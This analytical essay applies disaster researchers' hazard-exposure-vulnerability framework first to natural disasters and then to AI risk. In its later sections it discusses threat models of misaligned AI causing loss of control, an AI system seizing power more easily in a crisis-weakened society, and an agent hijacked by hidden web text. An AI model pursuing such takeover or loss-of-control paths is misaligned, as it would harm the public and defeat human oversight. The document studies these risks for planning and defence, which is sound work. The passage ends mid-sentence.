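Chile was more than ten times richer per person than Haiti. It also had strict building codes, which it had developed over decades of large earthquakes, including one of magnitude 9.5 in 1960. Haiti had no effective national code, and many of its concrete buildings contained too little steel to survive strong shaking.

However, the energy an earthquake releases is a poor measure of how hard it shakes a given house. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and began about 25 kilometres from the crowded capital, Port-au-Prince. Chile's began under the sea, farther from the largest cities. Some of the difference in deaths therefore comes from the hazard and from exposure.

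Experience may matter as well as wealth. Port-au-Prince had not had a major earthquake since the eighteenth century, so even a richer Haiti might have neglected the danger. Wisner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their approach in discussing Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which erupted in 1991 after lying dormant for 600 years. Comparing Haiti with Chile gives good evidence that vulnerability can make an enormous difference, but we can't tell from it how much was due to poverty, building codes, distance or experience, because all four differed at once.

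The wide range of estimates for Haiti is not unusual either. Death counts for the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles ranged from 33 to more than 150, depending on which deaths people attributed to the earthquake. Governments may also exaggerate a toll to attract aid, or understate it to avoid blame.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Researchers can compare cyclones that struck the coast of Bangladesh at different times. One killed at least 300,000 people in November 1970, and another killed about 140,000 in 1991. Cyclone Sidr, which was also very powerful, killed about 3,400 in 2007, and Cyclone Amphan killed a few dozen in 2020. The population more than doubled between 1970 and 2007, so the risk to each person fell even faster than the death toll.

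Forecasts, concrete shelters and tens of thousands of volunteers who carry warnings from village to village probably deserve much of the credit. But deaths also depend heavily on the height of the seawater surge, the tide and where the storm comes ashore. Sidr passed partly over the Sundarbans, a large mangrove forest that probably weakened its surge. Progress was also far from steady, since the 1991 deaths came two decades after work on the warning system had begun.

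It is also unclear whether the warnings reduced vulnerability in the strict sense. A family that walks to a shelter before the storm is less exposed because it has left the water's path, but its house is as weak as before. One could also say the family gained capacity, since it used a warning and a shelter to protect itself. Whichever term one uses, Bangladesh's success is strong evidence for preparing people.

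Bangladesh's experience is weaker evidence for starting with root causes. The country was still poor in 2007, and it had saved many lives without first removing the inequalities that lead people to live on exposed coasts. Some reviewers of *At Risk* worried that emphasizing root causes would distract from modest but life-saving work by governments. One critic thought that, at worst, views like those in the book amount to a call for social revolution. Others said the book relied on small improvements and neglected the political struggle against inequality. Wisner and colleagues reply that the model links large political causes to particular unsafe conditions, so people can act on either.

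### Worldwide death rates

Larger collections of data are less sensitive to the details of any one storm. The Red Cross compared 2,557 disasters triggered by natural events between 1991 and 2000, grouping countries by the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Wisner and colleagues report these averages:

| Country's level of human development | Deaths per disaster | Loss per disaster |
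|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,052 | $79 million |
| Medium | 145 | $209 million |
| High | 23 | $636 million |

The columns run in opposite directions because rich countries have more valuable things to lose. A shack worth a few hundred dollars may be everything its owner has. The averages also don't show how many people each disaster could have reached or how strong the hazards were.

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, took account of exposure. They analysed 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells from 1980 to 2016, recorded in a database kept by the insurer Munich Re. They drew a circle around the centre of each event, used maps to estimate how many people lived inside it, and divided the number of deaths by that population. They did this with circles of four sizes, from 50 to 400 kilometres in radius.

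Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average death rate fell by a factor of 6.5. Economic losses, as a share of economic output in the circle, fell nearly fivefold. The gap between richer and poorer countries also narrowed, but the death rate in poorer countries was still 4.4 times higher in the later period. An earlier study, *Global-scale river flood vulnerability in the last 50 years*, also found that death rates from river floods fell between 1960 and 2013 at every income level.

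These results support the weak thesis but fit poorly with the reasoning of 1976. Recorded disasters increased throughout the period that Formetta and Feyen studied, while vulnerability, as they measure it, fell. An increase in disasters therefore doesn't imply that people have become more vulnerable. Deadly floods and storms have become more frequent in Africa, and the University of Chicago attributes this mainly to population growth in flood-prone areas, which is a change in exposure.

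Formetta and Feyen's measure has several weaknesses:

- **The circles are guesses.** Formetta and Feyen expect the errors to be random and so to leave the trend intact. But if record-keepers have become better at noticing small floods, recent years will contain more events with few deaths and the same large circle, and the death rate will appear to fall even if nobody is safer.
- **Some deaths are missing.** Heatwaves appear deadlier in richer countries, probably because poorer ones record fewer of the deaths that heat causes. The database contains no deaths from drought at all.
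- **Later harm is missing.** As ClimateChangePost (2019) points out, the figures cover direct losses and leave out lost jobs, interrupted business and delayed effects on health.
- **The strength of the hazard is missing.** A lower death rate could mean weaker storms as well as safer people.

Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026), in *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, tried to fix the last problem by combining weather data with records of 7,061 disasters in 154 countries between 1990 and 2020, and using development scores for regions instead of whole countries. People in the least developed regions were 8.2 times as likely to die in a storm as people in the most developed ones, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 2 to 23). Teber and colleagues conclude that vulnerability affects the harm more than the hazard's intensity does,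 which is the testable version of the strong thesis.

They also found that the hazards behind recorded disasters were, on average, more intense in more developed regions, which suggests that it takes a stronger storm to cause a disaster there. Their comparison may therefore understate the benefits of development, because it leaves out storms that did too little damage in well-protected places to be recorded as disasters.

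The finding applies to the range of hazards in the sample, mostly floods, storms and landslides. Vulnerability seems to explain more if the hazards are similar in strength, and less if they include some that nobody could withstand. Wisner and colleagues leave mass extinctions out of their book for this reason. They treat the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–1919 as possible limits to their approach, since these pandemics apparently killed people largely regardless of social group.

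### Is the thesis true by definition?

Researchers have never agreed on what "vulnerability" means, as *The challenges of dynamic vulnerability and how to assess it* acknowledges. Wisner and colleagues apply the word only to people and include their capacity to cope and recover. Hammer and colleagues define it as exposure multiplied by susceptibility and apply it to buildings and ecosystems too. Formetta and Feyen separate it from exposure and measure it by the share of exposed people who die.

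The strong thesis that "there is no disaster without vulnerability" is true by definition if anyone a hazard harms counts as vulnerable to it. The villagers at Lake Nyos would then count as vulnerable because they needed oxygen, and the thesis would be uninformative. Similarly, researchers who infer a region's vulnerability from its death rate can't then use that vulnerability to explain the deaths. Teber and colleagues call death rates "imperfect proxies" for vulnerability because they also reflect the strength of the hazard.

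Neil Middleton and Phil O'Keefe, the latter a co-author of the 1976 paper, made a related complaint in 1998. They said that the models in *At Risk* could produce only a tautology, that poor people without resources are vulnerable. Wisner and colleagues answered that their analysis describes a vicious circle in the world, not a tautology. For example, a flood that destroys a family's tools leaves the family poorer and so less able to withstand the next flood.

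Disaster researchers also distinguish poverty from vulnerability, although the two often go together. Landslides destroy expensive houses in the hills around Los Angeles as well as slums in Rio de Janeiro. But the Californian owners usually chose the hillside for its view, have insurance and can keep earning, while a slum family may lose its home, its tools and its place near work all at once. An analyst has to explain how poverty produces a particular danger, such as living under an unstable slope.

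This reply answers Middleton and O'Keefe's objection better than it solves the problem of definition. To solve that problem, researchers have to measure vulnerability before the hazard arrives, using facts such as how strong walls are, how far warnings reach and how much people have saved. They can then check whether the people they identified as vulnerable were the ones who suffered.

### How well indices predict losses

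American planners often use indices that combine census data, such as income, age and language, into a vulnerability score for each neighbourhood. In *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (2019), Samuel Rufat and colleagues compared four of these indices with the effects of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the north-eastern United States in 2012, and accounted for the extent of flooding in each area. The indices were best at explaining how many people applied for housing assistance, and they explained property losses poorly.

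The poor result for property is partly expected. Wealthy owners have more to lose, so a good index of vulnerability need not predict losses in dollars. It would be more worrying if an index failed to predict who died, who became homeless or who never recovered. Indices may also work better for countries than for neighbourhoods, because differences between countries are much larger than those between districts of one city, and so easier to detect. In a study for the UN Development Programme that examined more than 200 possible indicators, the Human Development Index was the best predictor of deaths from extreme natural events between 1980 and 1999.

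District averages can also hide what puts particular people at risk. When the remnants of Hurricane Ida flooded New York City in 2021, 11 of the 13 people who died lived in basement apartments, according to Malm. A score based on a district's average income and age would not necessarily have identified them.

Wisner and colleagues have a similar objection to checklists of vulnerable groups. One study found many young, low-income single mothers living beside San Pedro harbour in Los Angeles. They had immigrated to the United States, spoke no English, and faced danger from cargo explosions, refinery fires and soil that amplifies earthquakes. Two miles away, other women lived in mansions overlooking the Pacific. A checklist that includes women as a vulnerable group would treat both groups alike, so Wisner and colleagues prefer to look for vulnerable situations, which people enter and leave as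 their lives change. Situations are harder to score, and the indices are a compromise between the theory and the data that governments happen to collect.

The failures of the indices are stronger evidence against the indices than against the weak thesis, since vulnerability can be important even if it is measured poorly. But defenders of the thesis can't give that answer indefinitely, because if no measure taken in advance could predict who would suffer, planners would have little reason to base their decisions on vulnerability.

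### Whom the label describes

In *Rendering the World Unsafe* (2001), the historian Greg Bankoff objected to the word "vulnerability". As Wisner and colleagues summarise his view, Western experts' ideas of disaster and vulnerability continue the colonial view of large parts of the world as tropical, poor and prone to disaster. Outsiders may then see the people who live there as helpless and make decisions for them.

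Wisner and colleagues accept that this description is accurate, but they find it hard to use for preventing disasters or improving relief, so they "leave it to one side". They seem to do so too quickly, because they also concede that local people may not cooperate when outsiders impose their own categories, and a relief effort that local people ignore will save fewer lives.

They answer this better elsewhere in the book, acknowledging that earlier work, including their own, risked presenting people as passive. Many researchers now study people's capacities alongside their vulnerability. After the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, for example, many working-class residents refused to move to the outskirts. They knew that fares from there would take a large part of their wages, and that living near work was one of the resources they depended on. A planner who saw only their vulnerability might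 have thought them foolish, but by asking them, the planner could have learned to look for safer housing in the same district.

### Hazards that people make

The 1976 argument assumed that hazards were not changing. Malm, who is sympathetic to the approach, thinks climate change has undermined this assumption. People now make many storms, floods and droughts worse by burning fossil fuels, so society is responsible for some of the hazard as well as the vulnerability. In one passage of *At Risk*, Wisner and colleagues classify global warming among the dynamic pressures that make people vulnerable. Malm objects that it belongs on the hazard side of their model, because warming produces stronger hazards. Wisner and colleagues say much the same in their discussion of famine, where they hold human action responsible for both the hazard and the vulnerability.

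Malm proposes a model in which the same social causes, such as the pursuit of profit from fossil fuels, can increase both the hazard and people's vulnerability to it. He still considers the older work "indispensable" for explaining vulnerability, and expects poor people to suffer first and most as the climate warms. But if people are producing the hazard, they can also produce less of it, so researchers can no longer justify concentrating on vulnerability by saying that nobody can prevent the hazard.

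Wisner and colleagues left technological hazards out of *At Risk* because they wanted to refute explanations that blame nature, and nobody blames nature for a factory explosion. They still think that studying vulnerability can help explain technological disasters, and briefly mention the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Poor families had settled densely around the plant for much the same reasons that lead others to build on dangerous hillsides. Better housing elsewhere would have left fewer people in the gas's path, but the company that ran the plant could also have prevented the leak.

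## Applying hazard, exposure and vulnerability to AI

In the 1970s, disaster researchers complained that their colleagues studied earthquakes but neglected the people whose houses collapsed. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, make a similar complaint about research on existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They say researchers have looked mainly for single events that could end civilisation directly, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. They accept that these dangers are real, but think a civilisation could also collapse slowly, through weaknesses that seem too dull to deserve attention. They call these slow collapses "boring apocalypses".

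### A formula borrowed from disaster studies

Liu and colleagues adapt the usual formula of disaster researchers:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues explain that a hazard is what kills us, vulnerability is how we die, and exposure is where the two meet. They add in a note that their formula is "not a mathematically valid equation", so it is no more exact than the UN's unspecified function. Their formula is mainly useful for suggesting possibilities that a list of hazards would miss. They argue that if a society is vulnerable enough, a hazard that could never destroy humanity by itself might begin a collapse that does. The collapse needs a trigger, but that could be a minor event, or many minor events that nobody notices. They make an exception for a few hazards so large that resilience would hardly matter.

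Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use almost the same formula in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They illustrate it with a chemical plant, whose owner can switch to less dangerous chemicals (reducing the hazard), build far from towns (reducing exposure) or give workers protective clothing (reducing vulnerability). They then match areas of AI safety research to the three factors. Alignment research makes AI systems less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, and robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. A fourth area, "systemic safety", acts on all three.

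Robustness research mostly reduces the vulnerability of the AI system. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023) defines vulnerability as a characteristic of an AI system, or of something related to it, that makes it susceptible to a hazard. A disaster planner would more likely mean the vulnerability of a hospital or its patients. Both uses make sense, but at different levels. If a hidden sentence on a web page can hijack an AI agent, that is a vulnerability of the agent, but for a company whose records the agent deletes, it is part of the hazard. An engineer could fix every such flaw and the company would still have no backups. AI researchers can therefore adopt the disaster formula and still leave out most of what disaster researchers wanted it to include.

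Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest dividing the product by people's ability to cope. They point out that this ability might be zero if humanity lost control of a powerful AI system, which would make the risk infinite. Taken literally, this doesn't help compare risks, because any two hazards that nobody could recover from would be infinitely risky, even if one were a thousand times more likely than the other. The division is more useful as a reminder that some losses are permanent.

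### Four kinds of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities by how they arise:

- **Ontological vulnerability** comes from being human and living where we do. People need a steady supply of food, water and air, so a long winter after a huge volcanic eruption could kill most of them.
- **Passive vulnerability** comes from omission. Nobody has built a system to deflect asteroids, for example, or effective global institutions for managing a crisis.
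- **Active vulnerability** comes from what people have built and how they live. Examples include security flaws in computer chips used all over the world, and a distrust of governments that makes people ignore instructions in a disaster. Liu and colleagues link this kind to negligence.
- **Intentional vulnerability** is one that somebody knowingly maintains for a purpose. An intelligence service might discover a flaw in the software that runs power stations and keep it secret, hoping to use it against a rival country.

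"Governing Boring Apocalypses" further divides passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. According to the paper, law and policy are likely to achieve least against ontological vulnerabilities, because legislation cannot change the laws of physics, and most against intentional ones.

Dividing vulnerabilities into passive, active and intentional helps to identify who could remove them. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack is passively vulnerable if nobody ever paid for backups. It is actively vulnerable if it bought backups but connected them to the same network as the records, so that one attack destroyed both. The vulnerability is intentional if an intelligence service knew about the flaw the attackers used but didn't disclose it. Whoever controls the hospital's budget could fix the first weakness, its technicians could fix the second, and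 the intelligence service could fix the third.

However, this brings back the difficulty of judging intention, which makes misuse and accident hard to apply. A manager who spent the backup money on a scanner may have overlooked the danger or knowingly accepted it, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Liu and colleagues concede that the line between passive and active is thin for institutions.

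AI appears in three parts of their scheme. They list it among new technologies that pose hazards and as an indirect exposure, one that results from arrangements people made for other reasons. They also classify misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability. This last classification is hard to defend because misalignment is by definition something the makers or users did not intend, even though they intended to build the technology. It is simpler to treat the misaligned system as a hazard, the hospitals and power grids it can reach as exposed, and their inability to operate without it as a vulnerability.

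Their discussion of AI itself is more persuasive. When they wrote, most research on existential risk from AI was about keeping a superintelligent system's goals aligned with humanity's. Liu and colleagues consider this work necessary, but argue that less capable AI could also contribute to a catastrophe. AI surveillance might help the police find someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda could make people so anxious and distrustful that governments pass rushed laws or stop cooperating with each other. Countries would then be less able to deal with climate change, dangerous pathogens and AI. A list of AI hazards would probably miss that kind of harm, because the eventual disaster might not involve AI.

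### Twenty hospital outages

Some invented numbers make the formula easier to test. Suppose that a country has 1,000 hospitals, and 40% of them run a records system that attackers know how to break into. In one year attacks reach 10% of those 400 hospitals, and half of the 40 hospitals reached lose service:

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 20 outages

The 40% measures exposure, the 10% measures the hazard and the 50% measures vulnerability. Halving any of them halves the number of outages.

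| Change | Hospitals exposed | Share of those attacked | Share of those losing service | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10% | 50% | 20 |
| Half as many hospitals run the system | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| Half as many attacks get through | 400 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Half as many attacked hospitals lose service | 400 | 10% | 25% | 10 |
| All three changes | 200 | 5% | 25% | 2.5 |

In one sense, hazard, exposure and vulnerability are inseparable. Nobody can say how many of the 20 outages were due to the attacks and how many to the hospitals' weakness, because every outage needed both. If we credited each factor with all the outages that removing it would prevent, the three factors would account for 60 outages, when only 20 happened.

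Dividing a change over time among the three factors is no easier. Suppose that ten years earlier each percentage was half as large, which gave 2.5 outages a year. If an analyst updates exposure first, then hazard, then vulnerability, the three updates add 2.5, 5 and 10 outages respectively. In the opposite order, vulnerability adds 2.5 and exposure adds 10. The analyst can correctly report that each factor doubled, but any division of the 17.5 extra outages among the factors depends on a convention.

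In practice, the factors are easy to separate. A software inventory shows which hospitals run the system, security logs show which ones attackers reached, and the hospitals know which of them lost service. People can also change each factor without changing the others. A hospital can buy a different records system, the supplier can block more attacks, and staff can keep backups and practise working on paper. If practising on paper costs half as much as the other measures and prevents as many outages, a health minister should choose it first, and doesn't need to decide how much of the blame belongs to vulnerability.

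The benefits of the two measures overlap. Halving the attacks prevents 10 outages, but halving vulnerability afterwards prevents only 5 more. If two agencies each promised to prevent 10, the minister might expect no outages when 5 would still occur.

Experts can still estimate vulnerability separately when there are no logs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports ratings from 1 to 5 of how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors are to each of 24 AI risks. The survey also covered severity and responsibility. These ratings are opinions, and an expert who thinks a risk is severe may therefore rate everyone as highly vulnerable to it.

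The hospital calculation also leaves out how outages are spread over time. Suppose all 400 exposed hospitals rent their system from one supplier. Nothing happens for nine years, then in the tenth an attack on the supplier reaches all of them and 200 lose service at once. The average is still 20 outages a year, but now the neighbouring hospitals are too full to take the patients, and some hospitals that would have coped alone may fail too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures could become correlated in this way if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure.

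Sienicki and Sienicki also reject a single formula for all AI risks that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access. A criminal can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, while a misaligned system might need a great deal of autonomy to do severe harm. The hospital calculation avoids this problem because it concerns one kind of attack on one kind of target. Three percentages for the effect of propaganda on an election would be much harder to justify, because people disagree about what would count as the equivalent of an outage.

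### Small harms that weaken a society

Earlier harm may also change vulnerability. If outages use up the hospitals' budgets and exhaust their staff, 60% of the hospitals attacked might lose service in the second year and 70% in the third. Outages would rise from 20 to 24 and then 28 even though the attacks had become no more frequent or skilful, so studying only the attacks would not explain the increase.

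*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this idea to whole societies. Its "decisive hypothesis" is the familiar one, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. Under its "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller disruptions gradually weaken political and economic systems until a triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. The disruptions begin locally but affect each other. For example, a financial crisis can damage trust in government, which makes the next crisis harder to manage.

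Her example is set in 2035. By then deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to tell real events from fake ones, criminals break into networks of household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and AI trading has made financial markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause economic crashes and riots. People no longer trust any source of information, so they cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

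The story shows how social problems that people usually discuss separately from existential risk could make a catastrophe worse. It gives less support to Kasirzadeh's claim that a modest shock could bring down a society that is fragile enough. Even for a healthy society, simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be one of the worst disasters in history, so much of the harm in the story comes from the size of the hazard.

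Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can quickly become global, but poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis needs more support and suggests testing it with computer simulations.

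Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a related argument that AI will cause several different harms, that these harms will interact so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. (A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that make each other worse.) Bales claims only that the argument is plausible enough to investigate.

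Most of the work is in the second step. Bales could have gone through the harms in pairs, but instead looks for ways in which AI might reduce a society's general ability to deal with problems, and finds four:

- **Unrest.** Unemployment and inequality could turn people against the state and make it harder to govern.
- **Exhaustion.** Each harm uses up money, staff and attention that people need for the next one. The WannaCry cyberattack, which did not depend on AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic the country's health systems had little capacity left for anything else.
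- **Indifference among the powerful.** Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may not notice how bad things have become, or may have little reason to act.
- **Confusion.** Disinformation and rapid change could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

This argument also matters for misalignment. Sceptics about an AI takeover often doubt that a system could be capable enough to seize power, or would want it enough to take the risk. Bales replies that both requirements are lower in a society already facing several crises. If people have handed most important decisions to AI and can no longer coordinate, a system needs less ability to take control and risks less by trying. A developer who measured only the system's capabilities and aims could therefore underestimate the danger, which also depends on the state of society.

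Bales chooses to focus on how things might go wrong, but acknowledges that harms can also interact in ways that help. For example, a dramatic AI accident might persuade governments to regulate AI carefully and so prevent other harms. In the hospital example, the first 20 outages might frighten the other hospitals into buying backups. If 40% of attacked hospitals lost service the next year and 30% the year after, outages would fall to 16 and then 12.

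Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual catastrophe neglect the possibility of opposition. Kasirzadeh's scenario is one of his two main examples. He objects that all the feedback in it makes matters worse and that society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised for and against new technologies and changed how others used them. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who mentions in a note that counteracting feedback can contain a problem up to some threshold, but it fits her story about 2035, in which nobody manages to resist. Jedlička does not find opposition reassuring, however, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

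Small harms can weaken a society or prepare it for larger ones, probably depending on how fast they come and whether anyone has the means to respond. A hospital can learn from an outage if it has money to spare, but if it is nearly bankrupt it may only become poorer. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales measures which effect is stronger for AI, so their work is best read as a description of how a gradual collapse could happen, not as evidence that one is under way.

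### Vulnerability that comes from depending on AI

Floods do not teach people to forget how to swim, but a useful technology can make people less able to manage without it. Suppose that the supplier in the hospital example releases an AI system that handles admissions, prescriptions and records. It is much more secure than the old one, so attacks reach only 5% of the hospitals that use it. Because it is so good, 80% of hospitals adopt it. After a few years their staff no longer remember how to work on paper, and 75% of the hospitals attacked lose service:

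1,000 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 30 outages

The safer product has increased outages from 20 to 30. If the hospitals had kept practising on paper, so that only half of those attacked lost service, there would still have been 20. An evaluator who tested the two systems would correctly report that the new one was more secure, but could not see the other two changes.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extreme form of this problem "enfeeblement", in which people delegate so many important functions to machines that humanity loses its know-how and can no longer govern itself. Farming offers a milder example. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's systemic environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security explains that relying too heavily on any one technique makes farming less resilient, because farmers need a variety of crops and methods to fall back on. The assessment adds that AI can lead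 communities to lose local knowledge. A farmer who follows an AI system's advice for twenty years may get better harvests in most years, but not know what to do when the system fails or the weather is unlike anything in its data.

People can also create vulnerability by giving AI systems too much access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that society may reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They think this is likely unless people manage it carefully, because companies and governments have strong economic and strategic reasons to use AI in important settings and to give it more freedom there. They advise limiting each system to the permissions its task requires. Permissions also affect exposure,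 because they determine which people and machines a faulty system can reach.

Dependence also makes it harder to respond to an emergency. In principle, the authorities could stop a dangerous AI system by shutting down the computers or networks it runs on. But *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure would itself do harm, and recommends preparing society to survive that harm. If hospitals cannot treat patients without the network, officials may hesitate to switch it off while there is still time. Keeping paper records in hospitals would reduce the risk by limiting the damage from a shutdown and by making officials more willing to order one.

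Bengio and colleagues describe uses of AI that should make people less vulnerable, such as detecting phishing emails, speeding up the development of medical countermeasures and rewriting old, insecure computer code. Even in the example, there would have been only 15 outages if just the original 400 hospitals had adopted the new system.

### An argument against the three-way division

A critic who wanted to stop sorting AI risks into misuse, accident and misalignment could combine these ideas into an argument with four premises:

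1. The harm that an AI hazard does depends on the vulnerability of the people it reaches.
2. The three-way division describes only hazards.
3. People neglect what their taxonomy leaves out.
4. Misuse, accidents and misalignment do harm through the same vulnerabilities.

If all four are true, people who rely on the three-way division will neglect measures that would reduce the harm from all three causes.

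The premise that harm depends on vulnerability has the best support, though most of the evidence comes from floods, storms and earthquakes. The hospital numbers only show what would follow if AI hazards worked the same way, and Liu and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Bales mainly offer scenarios. Still, backups and trained staff matter so much in other emergencies that it would be surprising if they made no difference in an AI-driven attack.

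The three-way division mostly describes hazards, since none of its definitions mentions the victims' circumstances. But many taxonomies add another category. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, lists enfeeblement, mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge as systemic risks, alongside misuse and misalignment. These are ways AI could weaken a society. This kind of category can still leave out weaknesses that AI did not create, such as a hospital's lack of backups.

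There is much less evidence that people neglect what a taxonomy leaves out. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that slowly accumulating harms may get less attention because a single catastrophe is easier to imagine and describe. That could be true even if nobody had written a taxonomy, so it doesn't show that the three-way division causes the neglect. Bales is a counterexample. He sorts harms into misuse, accidents and systemic harms, and counts harm from misaligned systems as accidental when no human intended it, but he still spends much of the paper on society's capacity to respond. However, the work of one careful philosopher doesn't show how a government department would behave.

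The premise about shared vulnerabilities is partly right. Stix and colleagues argue that either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control once AI systems have too much access, so limiting that access would help even if someone solved alignment. Some of the vulnerabilities are older than AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) concludes from 18 months of work on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing dangers. If so, a country that prepares for pandemics and cyberattacks in general will also be better prepared for ones involving AI.

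Other vulnerabilities matter for only one cause. A pensioner who trusts a familiar voice on the telephone is vulnerable to a fraudster, but her trust doesn't affect whether a faulty AI system can cause a power cut on her street. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend looking for shared vulnerabilities, but they also say that misalignment, harmful use and organisational failure may need different safeguards. Researchers could investigate how much vulnerabilities overlap by checking whether the same sectors are highly vulnerable to many AI risks, and whether the same measures would protect them.

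Even if all the critic's premises were true, it would follow only that planners need information about vulnerability as well as causes. A health minister who has recorded which hospitals lack backups may still want to know whether an outage began with a criminal, whom the police can arrest, or with a misaligned system, which only its developer can retrain.

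## When the cause matters: adversaries and overwhelming hazards

The calculation that gave 20 hospital outages treated the number of attacks as fixed, whatever the hospitals did. That is reasonable for software faults but not for criminals. Suppose that 200 of the 400 exposed hospitals install backups that prevent any loss of service. If 40 faults strike the 400 hospitals at random, about 20 will hit protected hospitals harmlessly and the other 20 will cause 10 outages. But criminals who can tell which hospitals have backups will aim all 40 attacks at the other 200, so there will still be 20 outages, all at hospitals without backups.

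An attacker, unlike an earthquake, looks for weak targets, and a capable misaligned AI system might too. If so, planners need to know something about the cause to decide how to reduce vulnerability, which is a good reason to keep causes in a taxonomy.

### Cox's objection to the product formula

The US Department of Homeland Security has used a formula for terrorism much like the one disaster researchers use for floods:

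risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that planners who rely on scores from this formula can spend their money badly. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The formula ignores correlations between these terms, and the risks it gives for separate targets can't simply be added up. The scores don't show how best to divide a budget, and their inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

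In an invented example, a successful attack would cost $100 million at site A and $60 million at site B. Each site has a vulnerability of 0.5, meaning an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, so the expected loss from an attack is $50 million at A and $30 million at B. If a single random event is equally likely to strike either site, the expected loss is $40 million. If an attacker chooses the site with the higher expected loss, the attack hits A and the expected loss rises to $50 million.

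| Protection | Expected loss if A is struck | Expected loss if B is struck | One random event | Attacker who picks the worse site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| A's vulnerability cut to 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| A's vulnerability cut to 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| A's cut to 0.2 and B's to 0.3 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

If a planner uses the formula with a fixed threat of 0.5 at each site, making A invulnerable appears to reduce the risk from 40 to 15. Against an attacker, the loss falls only to 30, because the attacker moves to B. Protecting A raises the probability of an attack on B from 0 to 1, a kind of correlation that the formula leaves out. Cutting A's vulnerability from 0.2 to 0 saves 10 if events are random but nothing if they are attacks.

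The plans in the last two rows each reduce vulnerability by a total of 0.5. If a given reduction costs the same at every site, the best use of the money against random events is to spend it all on A, but the best of these plans against an attacker is to divide it. Two planners who agree on how vulnerable each site is could therefore still need different plans if one faces random events and the other faces an attacker.

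Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that gives the best result after that response. The last column of the table is a small model of this kind.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker's response is hard to predict if the attacker knows things the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example that could apply to two port cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success at one port and a 60% chance at the other. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can either protect one port heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut the deaths at either to 200,000.

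The best defence depends on what the attacker can learn before choosing a port. Suppose he cares only about succeeding and can find out in advance whether an attack on the more vulnerable port would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he attacks there. Otherwise he tries the other port. Heavy protection of the more vulnerable port then saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection of both saves 576,000. If his research could barely change the odds, he would have little reason to attack the other port, and heavy protection would be the better choice. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out therefore has no single correct probability to put into the formula. Brown and Cox recommend considering the whole range of plausible probabilities and choosing the defence with the least bad worst case.

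An estimate of how likely an attack is can also change that likelihood if the attacker learns of it, whereas an earthquake forecast doesn't affect whether the earthquake happens. In another of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking, expects defences against the top two, thinks the bottom two would probably fail, and picks the one in the middle. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening.

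Past records can mislead defenders too. Brown and Cox imagine two methods of attack, one of which succeeded in 46% of past attempts and the other in only 11%. The defender would naturally protect against the method that succeeds more often. But skilled attackers had made most of the attempts with that method:

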